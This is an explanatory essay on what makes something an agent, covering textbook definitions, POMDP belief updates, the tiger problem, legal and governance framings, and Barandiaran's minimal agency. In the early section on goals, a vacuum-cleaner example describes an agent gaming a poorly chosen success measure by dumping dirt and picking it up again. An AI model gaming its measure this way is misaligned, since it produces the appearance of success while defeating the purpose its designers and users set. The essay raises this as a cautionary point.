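# What Makes Something an Agent: Perceiving, Deciding and Acting under Uncertainty, and the Difference between Agents and Tools

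## What is a definition of agency supposed to do?

In the sense shared by artificial intelligence, biology and the philosophy of action, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. People and dogs are agents on nearly every account, and many researchers would add robots and some computer programs. The word comes from the Latin for "to do", and in everyday use it can mean either anyone who acts or someone who acts for another person with their permission, as an estate agent does. AI researchers mostly use the first meaning, and lawyers the second.

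The standard textbook definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). It defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a mouth for effectors. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for effectors. A program's inputs and outputs may both be strings of bits.

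The robot vacuum cleaner in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the rest of the basic vocabulary. It works in a world of two squares, A and B. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, which here means the squares and the dirt on them. An observation is the information it receives at one moment, which here is which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Even in this tiny world the observation is partial, because it includes nothing about the other square. The cleaner's possible actions are to move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

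A policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into the next action. One policy for the cleaner is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Roli's lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, adapted from the book, express a policy as a function f : P* → A, where P is the set of possible observations, P* the set of all finite sequences of them, and A the set of actions. One could write the function as a table with a row for each sequence, but the table soon becomes unmanageably large. The cleaner has four possible observations, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, conceivable sequences of ten. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for a program that only plays chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. A practical agent therefore uses a compact program that computes each entry when needed.

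A goal is whatever counts as success. In the textbook account, an outside observer sets the measure of success, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. The choice of measure matters because a poor one can reward the wrong behavior. If the measure is the amount of dirt the cleaner picks up, the cleaner can score very well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again.

This definition is easy to apply, because a system counts as an agent once we can draw a boundary around it and name what crosses the boundary in each direction. The problem is that almost anything qualifies. Roli's slides list thermostats alongside humans and robots, and another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, includes a lamp among its examples. Russell and Norvig themselves discuss the clock, a "degenerate" agent with no observations, since nothing that happens around it affects the movement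 of its hands.

They do not regard this as a defect. They say the notion of an agent is meant to help people analyse systems, not to divide the world into agents and everything else. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but in their later edition they remark that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". The definition therefore leaves readers to decide what counts as an agent by judging whether it is useful to view it as one. That is reasonable in a book about how to build things, but it is not much help to someone who wants to know which things are agents.

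The textbook definition also doesn't explain its own terms. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object in *Defining Agency* that most definitions of this kind rely on intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal, which need clarifying before anyone can tell whether a given system is an agent. For example, the textbook wording allows us to say that a bathroom scale perceives the weight of the person standing on it and acts by turning its dial.

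### A tighter definition

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. They pointed out that every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. Franklin and Graesser defined an "autonomous agent" as a system that is situated within an environment, is part of it, and senses and acts on it over time. The system does this "in pursuit of its own agenda" and so as to affect what it senses later.

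The definition's first clause makes agency relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. The words "over time" exclude a payroll program, which runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". The clause about later sensing also excludes the program, because its output does not normally change what it reads next. The agenda clause covers both the evolved drives of animals and goals that a designer has built into software, so "own" cannot mean "self-chosen".

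This standard separates programs by how they run, even if they do the same task. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent by this standard, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be.

Franklin and Graesser concede that a thermostat and a bacterium still meet their definition. The bacterium is easier to accept. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient as a widely accepted paradigm of agency, and it satisfies the stricter biological conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings and to regulate its own activity by norms. The thermostat qualifies because Franklin and Graesser interpret "so as to affect what it senses" causally, to mean that the system's present actions may affect its later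 sensing. A thermostat that switches on a heater meets that condition. It also has an agenda, the temperature on the dial, since designed-in goals count. Anyone who wants to exclude it must say what makes an agenda the system's own, which the definition does not specify. Franklin and Graesser thought the class was too large to be useful as it stood and meant others to narrow it by adding properties such as learning or the ability to communicate.

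They also raise a case that they leave open. What if the payroll program called itself on a certain day of the month?

### Six test cases

Franklin and Graesser suspected that every definition they surveyed came from the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs did too. Using a fixed set of cases helps guard against this. The six cases below range from a system that hardly anyone would call an agent to one that the software industry routinely calls an agent.

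- A rock rolls down a hill, changing course wherever it strikes something.
- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below a set temperature, and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A bacterium swims towards food, following a rising concentration of sugar.
- A route planner takes a starting point and a destination from a driver and displays the quickest way between them.
- A scheduled script runs every night at two o'clock and deletes all files more than thirty days old.
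- A language-model agent, in which ordinary software runs a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a loop, receives an instruction to fix a bug, then reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and continues in the light of the results.

### Explaining, predicting, finding risk, assigning blame

Whether any of these should count as an agent depends partly on why someone is asking. They may want to predict or explain what a system does. A regulator may want to know where harm is likely to come from, and a court may want to know who is responsible for it.

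To predict what a system will do, we need to know only its policy. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root function, which could in principle look up its answers in an enormous table or compute them by Newton's method, which improves a first guess step by step. The display is the same either way, so someone who only wants to predict it can ignore the difference, but someone explaining how the calculator got its answer has to say which method it used.

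Some theorists also want an explanation of what starts an action. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) compares two approaches to agency on this point. The first is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Such prediction doesn't require knowing how action begins, since a person could forecast a thermostat perfectly for years without asking. The paper favours the second approach, agent determinism, because it at least attempts to explain how action begins.

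For risk, degrees are more useful than a dividing line. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as a yes-or-no property and list four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world with no human in between;
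- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if its makers had designed it to achieve some quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses what to read and writes up the results. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer specifies which papers are relevant, and no longer can. Chan and colleagues want their definition to capture this loss of control, which leads them to some unusual conclusions. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. That seems an odd reason in a theory of action, but it is sensible in a guide to where unforeseen harm will come from.

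Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and grade systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They do not require agents to have humanlike mental states. They grade autonomy because a system that only executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous testing and monitoring. A single standard for both would either hamper the workflow system or leave the independent one under-supervised.

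In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define AI agents by competence, as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as well as human experts. They define agents this way because they worry that such systems could do anything that human criminals do with a computer. A bug-fixing system that performed at a beginner's level would not meet the definition, no matter how many steps it took without help.

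Responsibility raises a different problem, because much of the law makes liability depend on intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs lack human-like intentions, and they fear that the use of these programs could therefore escape liability. They propose treating the programs as agents that act on behalf of people, and holding those people to objective standards such as reasonable care. Suppose a user asks a language model to list a public figure's crimes and it invents some. To win a defamation suit, the public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Looking for actual malice in the model makes no sense, but a court can still ask whether its designers were negligent. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, so the court need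 not determine whether the model perceives or decides anything. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, again without making the system a legal person.

Some writers would rather drop the word "agent". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency implies an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, whereas AI systems take their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers put in. It also argues that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that deploy them. The appeal to determinism is weak, since it would count equally against human beings if their brains turned out to be deterministic. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility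 but draw the opposite conclusion, that people who rule out machine agency in advance will fail to notice when they are handing control to machines. Much of this disagreement is about what the word should be used for. If "agent" implies responsibility, it is a bad name for a product whose makers ought to pay for the damage, but if it implies only a certain kind of risk, it excuses nobody. The public may still hear "agent" and blame the machine, however the word is defined.

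In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) would prefer AI researchers to share minimum requirements for calling something an agent. The complaint that the term has been diluted is fair. One paper at an AI conference used "agent" for a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, while another at the same conference used it for systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Competing benchmarks for "agents" also rest on their builders' assumptions. Bent would require an agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. This definition would work well for comparing software, but it would exclude bacteria, which make no plans, and a biologist would take that as a refutation. That need not trouble Bent,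 who sets the philosophical concept of agency aside, because a definition can suit one purpose and not another. Agreeing on the wording would not settle what counts as an agent either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the answer also depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary.

### Agents and tools

The user of a tool decides what to do next, whereas an agent decides for itself, based on what it observes. The search engine and the automatic literature reviewer differ in this way. A route planner is a tool because it proposes a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, therefore used one as his model when he suggested in 2012 that powerful AI might be built as a tool. Franklin and Graesser drew a similar contrast when they wrote that an agent doesn't need another entity to feed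 it input, or to interpret and use its output.

However, the contrast covers two separate questions: whether a person starts the work and whether the system chooses the steps. The nightly script starts without anyone at the keyboard, then applies one fixed rule to every file. The bug-fixing system does nothing until somebody gives it the job, then chooses which file to open, what to change and when to stop.

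## How does a system perceive, decide and act when it is uncertain?

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its movements and sensors are unreliable. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner.

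Each turn of the robot's loop starts with an observation, perhaps that it has reached a corner. The robot combines this with its map and its record of recent movements to update its belief state, which is the probabilities it assigns to the places where it might be. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. It then compares the available actions, such as driving on as if it were on the fourth floor or stopping to read a sign on the wall. To calculate an action's expected value, it multiplies the value of every possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest expected value, which may not have the intended effect, and then observes again.

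The belief state has to be a full set of probabilities. A single best estimate with a margin of error, which engineers often use to track a vehicle, would not work here. If the robot is probably on either the fourth or the seventh floor, that estimate could average the two and place the robot between them, where it almost certainly isn't.

The robot works in a closed loop, meaning that it observes the results of its actions and those results can change what it does next. In an open loop, nothing that happens along the way can change the actions. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* uses a toaster as its example of an open loop, since it heats for the time on the dial whatever the bread looks like. Its example of a closed loop is a driver who watches the car's position on the road and adjusts the steering.

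Many systems mix the two. An autonomous car, as the forum post *Feedback is central to agency* describes, observes the traffic, searches for a plan for the next few seconds or minutes, starts to follow it, and then plans again from what it observes next. Some recent definitions use the closed loop to define an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to distinguish language-model agents from single model calls and fixed scripts. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject partly by continuous feedback between a system and the physical world.

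### The decision process and the belief update

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives evidence about the state of its environment and never the state itself. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the environment got there. The model has six parts:

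- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions the agent can take;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the reward, a number for how good it is to take action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′.

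The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. In many versions, later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor once for each step of delay.

After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief state by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state s before it acted, and b′(s′) is the probability it gives to state s′ afterwards. The sum in square brackets is a prediction that adds up the chances of reaching s′ from every state s the environment might have been in. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation given the action and the old belief, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

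Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can detect only whether it is at the goal. When it tries to move east or west, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. If there is no square in that direction, it stays where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4, and it moves east without finding the goal. Predicting the effect of the move alone gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not finding the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the others gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without finding the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736, so the agent has a good idea of where it is even though it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

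An agent without any memory would do much worse. The office robot would have to do the same thing in every place that looked the same, and could go round in circles forever. At the other extreme, it could store every observation it made, but a policy covering every possible history would be as unmanageable as the vacuum cleaner's table. The belief state avoids both problems. If the agent has computed it correctly, the rest of its history would add no information about the present state.

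The agent can therefore choose its actions from the belief state alone. Without discounting, the expected value of taking action a with belief b is

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects. In the second, b′ is the belief it would hold after observing o, and V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. An action can therefore score well by bringing reward now or by leading to beliefs that let the agent choose better later.

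### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues show how this works in a problem with only two states. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. It earns 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. In their version, the game restarts whenever the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed at random. It is easy to work out by hand a simpler version in which the agent must eventually open a door and the game then ends.

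At first each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one immediately is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. The left side gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right side 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, and after rescaling the agent is 85% confident that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door would still be worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and the agent needs to be about 91% confident before opening a door is worth more than zero. An agent that kept only its best guess about the tiger, and not its confidence, would open the door anyway.

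A second sound on the left raises the confidence to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 97%. If the second sound comes from the right, the two cancel and the agent is back at 50%. The agent's confidence therefore depends only on the difference between the number of sounds from the left and the number from the right.

Consider the rule "listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door". The sounds come in pairs. A pair agrees with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and otherwise the agent starts afresh, so it needs 1/0.745 pairs on average, or about 2.7 sounds. It then opens the right door 97% of the time. The rule is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 − 2.7, which is about +4.0. The same kind of calculation gives the values of the other rules:

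| Lead required | Chance of choosing the prize | Value of opening then | Average number of sounds | Value of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

A lead of three is best. Once the agent has it, opening the door is worth 9.4. Certainty could add only 0.6, which is less than the 1 the agent would lose by listening for another sound.

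In the repeated, discounted game, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is best for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is. The difference arises because every extra sound delays the next prize. Even without discounting, if we count each sound and each opening as one step, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

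### Acting in order to find out

Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent loses a point each time it listens. Every good rule in the table still begins with listening, only because of what it reveals. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better the agent can expect to do with the information than without it. An agent should gather information only when that value exceeds the points lost in getting it. Being told where the tiger is would be worth 55 points to an agent that otherwise had to open a door at once, since it would get 10 instead of an expected −45. It would be worth only about 4.8 points to an agent that could listen for itself.

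Information has this value only if it can change what the agent does. The open-loop plan "listen three times, then open the left-hand door" is worth −48, three points worse than not listening. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) proves more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is a limit to how far a closed loop can reduce the expected cost below that of the best open-loop plan. The limit depends on the mutual information between the system's actions and the states of its environment, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

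A system can also use feedback and still undervalue information. An agent might update its belief after every sound but always plan as if it would never hear another. It would then treat listening as a penalty with no benefit and open a door immediately. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, reserve the term "closed-loop" for controllers that take future observations into account, and call those that use only past observations "feedback" controllers. Both kinds are closed loops in the wider sense used here.

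Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a controller with two moves in which to keep a drifting quantity near zero. In one of their seven cases, it is uncertain whether the input pushes the quantity up or down, and the controller's best estimate is that the input has no effect. Four methods set the first input to zero, since on average an input would achieve nothing and would add to the penalty. This gave them no information about the input's effect, and their average penalty was 24.1. A method that accounted for the value of later observations made a definite first push, observed the result and reduced the average penalty to 18.7. The best possible first push would have reduced it to 17.6.

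That method did not perform best in any of the other six cases. Pushing hard on an input of unknown strength is risky, so the need for caution outweighed the benefit of experimenting, and the simpler methods picked up useful information by accident. The result supports experimenting only when a system would otherwise learn nothing.

Listening for a tiger only provides information, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in general every action both changes the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask for directions learns the way but arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end learns from the crash that the route is blocked. The POMDP therefore gives every action a single expected value that covers both effects, with no separate category for information-gathering actions.

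### Is uncertainty necessary?

If nothing were uncertain, an agent would have no reason to gather information by listening at doors or reading signs. Bertsekas (2019), in *Exact Dynamic Programming*, works through a problem of scheduling four operations, A, B, C and D, with everything known in advance. The cost of each operation depends on what came before it. Working backwards from the end, he finds that the best schedule beginning with A costs 13, while the best beginning with C costs 10. The best order is therefore C, A, B, D, and nothing that happens during the work can improve on it. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that a simple list of actions is enough when the starting state is known and actions have predictable effects.

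A machine that only ran through that list would work in an open loop and perceive no more than Russell and Norvig's clock does. Suppose a second machine checks which operations are complete before each step, then works out the best one to do next. It perceives, decides and acts, so it is an agent by the textbook definition, yet it does the same work at the same cost as the first machine. The POMDP allows for such cases, because a fully known world is one in which every probability is 0 or 1. A system can therefore be an agent without being uncertain about anything, although its sensors then give it no advantage.

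*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) derives the best policy for a control theory problem in which the state is a list of numbers that the agent can observe exactly. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus random noise, and the penalties are proportional to the squares of the state and the action. The best action is a weighted sum of the numbers in the present state, with weights that depend on how many steps remain but not on the amount of noise. Without noise, a plan worked out at the start would produce the same actions. With noise, the system drifts from the course that the plan assumes, so the agent does better by observing the state at each step and choosing its action from that.

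The opposite case is a system that copes with an uncertain world but has no explicit beliefs about it. A timer that runs a room's heater for twenty minutes in every hour works as long as the weather never changes and nobody opens a window. A thermostat copes with both, although it does not represent probabilities or even remember the last reading. *Feedback is central to agency* gives the more impressive example of a tree, which puts less growth into a shaded spot, replaces a lost limb and shifts its roots when its water moves. As far as anyone knows, it does this without any internal search among plans.

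The tiger problem can be solved even without explicit beliefs. An agent that follows the lead-of-two rule needs to remember only whether it has heard equally many sounds from each side and, if not, which side is one ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues automatically extract a small controller like this from the full solution. It has a few internal positions, each of which specifies an action, and each observation moves it to another position. It acts as well as an agent that recalculates its probabilities after every sound. Anyone who knows the problem could translate each position into a probability, so in a sense the belief is there, but the controller never uses that probability. Such shortcuts matter because exact solutions take a lot of computation. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even their improved algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

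*Feedback is central to agency* treats beliefs as a by-product of dividing the work into perception and planning, a convenient way for one part of the system to pass its results to another. In principle, a self-driving car could search through plans and explanations of its sensor data together, but it would have to keep all its old data and repeat many calculations. This view is persuasive as engineering, and it suggests that a definition of agency that required explicit beliefs would cover only one kind of design.

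*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. If somebody rewired a heater so that switching it on cooled the room, a thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. The paper excludes thermostats because they can't revise their policy, which is different from saying that they aren't uncertain.

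A system does not have to be uncertain itself to be useful under uncertainty. The people who installed a thermostat did not know when the weather would change, so they chose a device that would work whatever happened. Uncertainty like theirs explains why closed loops are useful and why designers build them, and perhaps why evolution has produced so many.

### What the model takes for granted

A POMDP defines a good decision exactly, but only after somebody has specified its six parts. Kaelbling and colleagues state the problem as finding the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". They leave open how an agent might acquire the model.

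This affects even the quality of the decisions. The agent's 97% confidence after two agreeing sounds is justified only if each sound's error is independent of the last. Suppose the errors come from an echo that misleads the agent every time or not at all. Two sounds will then always agree, and the agent will open a door with 97% confidence while being right only 85% of the time. The lead-of-two rule would be worth −8.5 instead of +4.0. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge the general point, noting that their agent can appear to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that its beliefs match the true probabilities because the model behind them is correct.

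For deciding what counts as an agent, the more serious problem is that the model takes the answer as given. Bertsekas translates the AI term "agent" into control engineering as "decision maker or controller", and "environment" as "system". Someone has to decide which part is the controller before using the mathematics, and different boundaries may work equally well.

An agent's possible actions also depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. In an example from *Agents and Environments*, an agent that buys household supplies issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The purchase may fail because the store has run out or the price has changed. If the agent is only the software, its action is to send the order, and the store is part of the environment. If the agent is the whole purchasing system, its action is to buy the paper, and a failed order is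 a fault within the agent.

The reward is the least constrained part. An agent that always opens the door it believes hides the tiger does terribly under the rewards above. If we swap the two rewards, so that finding the tiger earns 10 points and finding the prize loses 100, the same behavior becomes excellent. Nothing in the model determines which set of rewards is the agent's own. Replacing rewards with goals would not help, since Kaelbling and colleagues note that a problem stated in terms of one can generally be converted into the other.

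Even the rock rolling downhill fits if we have enough freedom in how we describe it. If its only action is "roll" and its reward is zero in every state, its policy is optimal because no other policy is possible. The mathematics does not rule this out, so any reason for denying that the rock is an agent has to come from elsewhere, such as an account of what makes a boundary, an action or a goal belong to the system itself.

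## What is the least a system needs in order to be an agent?

The rolling rock fits the mathematics of decision-making only because somebody else chooses its boundary, its actions and its rewards. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues propose that a genuine agent supplies these things itself. They start from a description that they expect to be uncontroversial: an agent does something by itself, in some environment, in line with a goal or norm. They turn this into three conditions:

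- individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings;
- interactional asymmetry: the system, and not only its environment, regulates how the two affect each other;
- normativity: the system's activity can succeed or fail by a goal or norm of its own.

They hold that something is an agent if and only if it meets all three. This is minimal agency, which requires no beliefs, intentions or reflection. Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. Starting with minimal agency avoids this difficulty.

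### A boundary of its own

An observer can draw a boundary around anything. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a "workplace" made up of a table, a pen, paper, a computer and a lamp. The grouping is useful to whoever works there, but nothing about the objects themselves makes them a unit. Even when parts are physically joined, as in a clock, someone with an interest in telling the time still has to say which parts belong to it as a clock.

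Their main argument for individuality draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an artifact has an identity only because people give it one, and that those people must already have an identity. If every agent needed an observer to separate it from its environment, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore define their own boundaries, and Jonas thought living organisms do.

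The argument is sound, but it shows only that self-defining individuals exist, while the condition requires every agent to be one. The regress stops as soon as some observers define themselves, and nothing in the argument prevents those observers from then drawing the boundaries of other agents, such as robots.

### The source of the action

An agent is also supposed to be a source of activity, not just something that is acted on. One way to make this precise is to ask where the energy for the activity comes from. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane uses its own energy, whereas a cell that bursts when water floods in does not. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman took this approach, as did Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno.

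Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent must supply the energy for its actions, and they give gliding birds as a counterexample. The wind supplies most of the energy that carries a gliding bird, and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, but gliding towards a target is still something the bird does. We could say that the wing movements cause the flight, but "cause" would then no longer mean "supply the energy".

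A second approach measures influence statistically. A system counts as the source of changes in its surroundings if changes inside it regularly come first and help to predict them. This approach has trouble distinguishing a dive into the sea from a fall off a cliff. Gravity and air resistance dominate the descent in both cases, so the two events differ physically for only a split second at the edge. A statistical measure would probably miss that difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls. Such measures also tend to assume that the pattern of influence is stable over time and close to linear, which is often untrue of living things.

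The alternative that Barandiaran and colleagues propose is weaker than causation. An agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They express this in three equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the change in each state depends on both states. The third introduces an asymmetry, because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, for a limited time. The environment may change them too, but typically only by accident.

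A diver standing on a cliff interacts with the ground until a sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in S, ends that interaction and begins free fall. The same two equations then describe the diver and someone who has slipped, but only the diver caused the change. A few metres from the edge, the same movements would produce only a hop, so their effect depends on the rest of Q. The equations also fit the bird, since tilting a wing changes how the wind acts on it. An agent doesn't have to change its interactions constantly, and in the extreme case it may only be able to end one.

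A thermostat also satisfies the equations. Let S be the state of the thermostat, E the temperature of the room and p whether the heater is on. The thermostat changes p, and p changes how the room warms up. However, we could equally treat the heater's switch as another variable in S, and then the asymmetry would disappear from the equations. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between a condition and a variable is often up to the person building the model, and that a more principled account would be desirable. As it stands, this condition excludes very little without the other two.

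### Being able to fail

Parkinson's tremor shows why the first two conditions are not enough. The patient is an individual, and the movements come from the patient's own body, but nobody would call them actions, because they serve no goal or norm.

A norm, in this sense, is something a system can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find food. The law of gravity is not a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the norm must come from the system itself. The textbook account allows an outside observer to set the measure of success, which they consider insufficient because an observer can judge anything by any standard.

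They apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium following a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

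The gas has no boundary except the one its container imposes. In passive osmosis, the cell does nothing to drive water across its membrane, even if the result is good for the cell. The warmth also keeps the kitten's temperature within the range in which it can live, but its mother does the moving. (This assumes that the mother is part of the kitten's environment, which some critics say is the observer's choice.) The bacterium propels itself, and its success in reaching food affects its survival.

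These verdicts apply to particular interactions, not whole creatures. A kitten that crawls to its mother for warmth is acting, and so is a person with Parkinson's disease who pours a cup of tea.

None of the five cases fails only the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues think individuality is a precondition for the other two, since the activity and the norms have to belong to something. Their view of agency therefore depends mostly on their account of how a system could define itself and have norms of its own.

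### Staying in existence as a goal

They answer both questions with self-maintenance. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that continually rebuilds itself and its membrane. If the reactions stop, the cell falls apart. The cell therefore makes its own boundary, and some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, which runs on three reactions:

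A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is membrane material. One trip around the loop turns one molecule of A into two, using one molecule of food and producing one molecule each of waste and membrane material. The loop makes more of its own ingredients, and the membrane keeps them together.

If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the protocell can replace it. If the membrane lets in too little food, the loop runs down, and if it lets in too much, the protocell bursts. The laws of chemistry allow all of these outcomes. For Barandiaran, each part ought to do whatever the protocell needs from it to keep existing. The protocell becomes an agent when it also regulates its interactions with the environment to meet those needs, for example by controlling what passes through the membrane or by swimming towards food.

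The final definition given by Barandiaran and colleagues generalises from such cases. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if:

- it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated, and the network as a whole depends on conditions in the environment;
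- it changes the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes in the network.

The network determines where the system ends. For example, a plant depends on the sun, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun is part of the plant's environment. The network also provides the norms, because some changes would destroy the network. The second requirement provides the asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the definition isn't circular, because none of its terms presupposes agency.

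This gives a reason for excluding the rock. Barandiaran classes rocks and planetary systems as structures that physical forces hold together. They do no work to stay as they are, and they change only when something disturbs them. Tornadoes are harder to exclude because they sustain themselves for a while. So do Bénard cells, the circulating patterns that form when someone heats a layer of liquid from below. In both cases, the overall pattern helps keep its parts moving in step. But a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes, and Bénard cells vanish when the heating stops. Their molecules also have no specialised roles, unlike A, B, C and M in the protocell.

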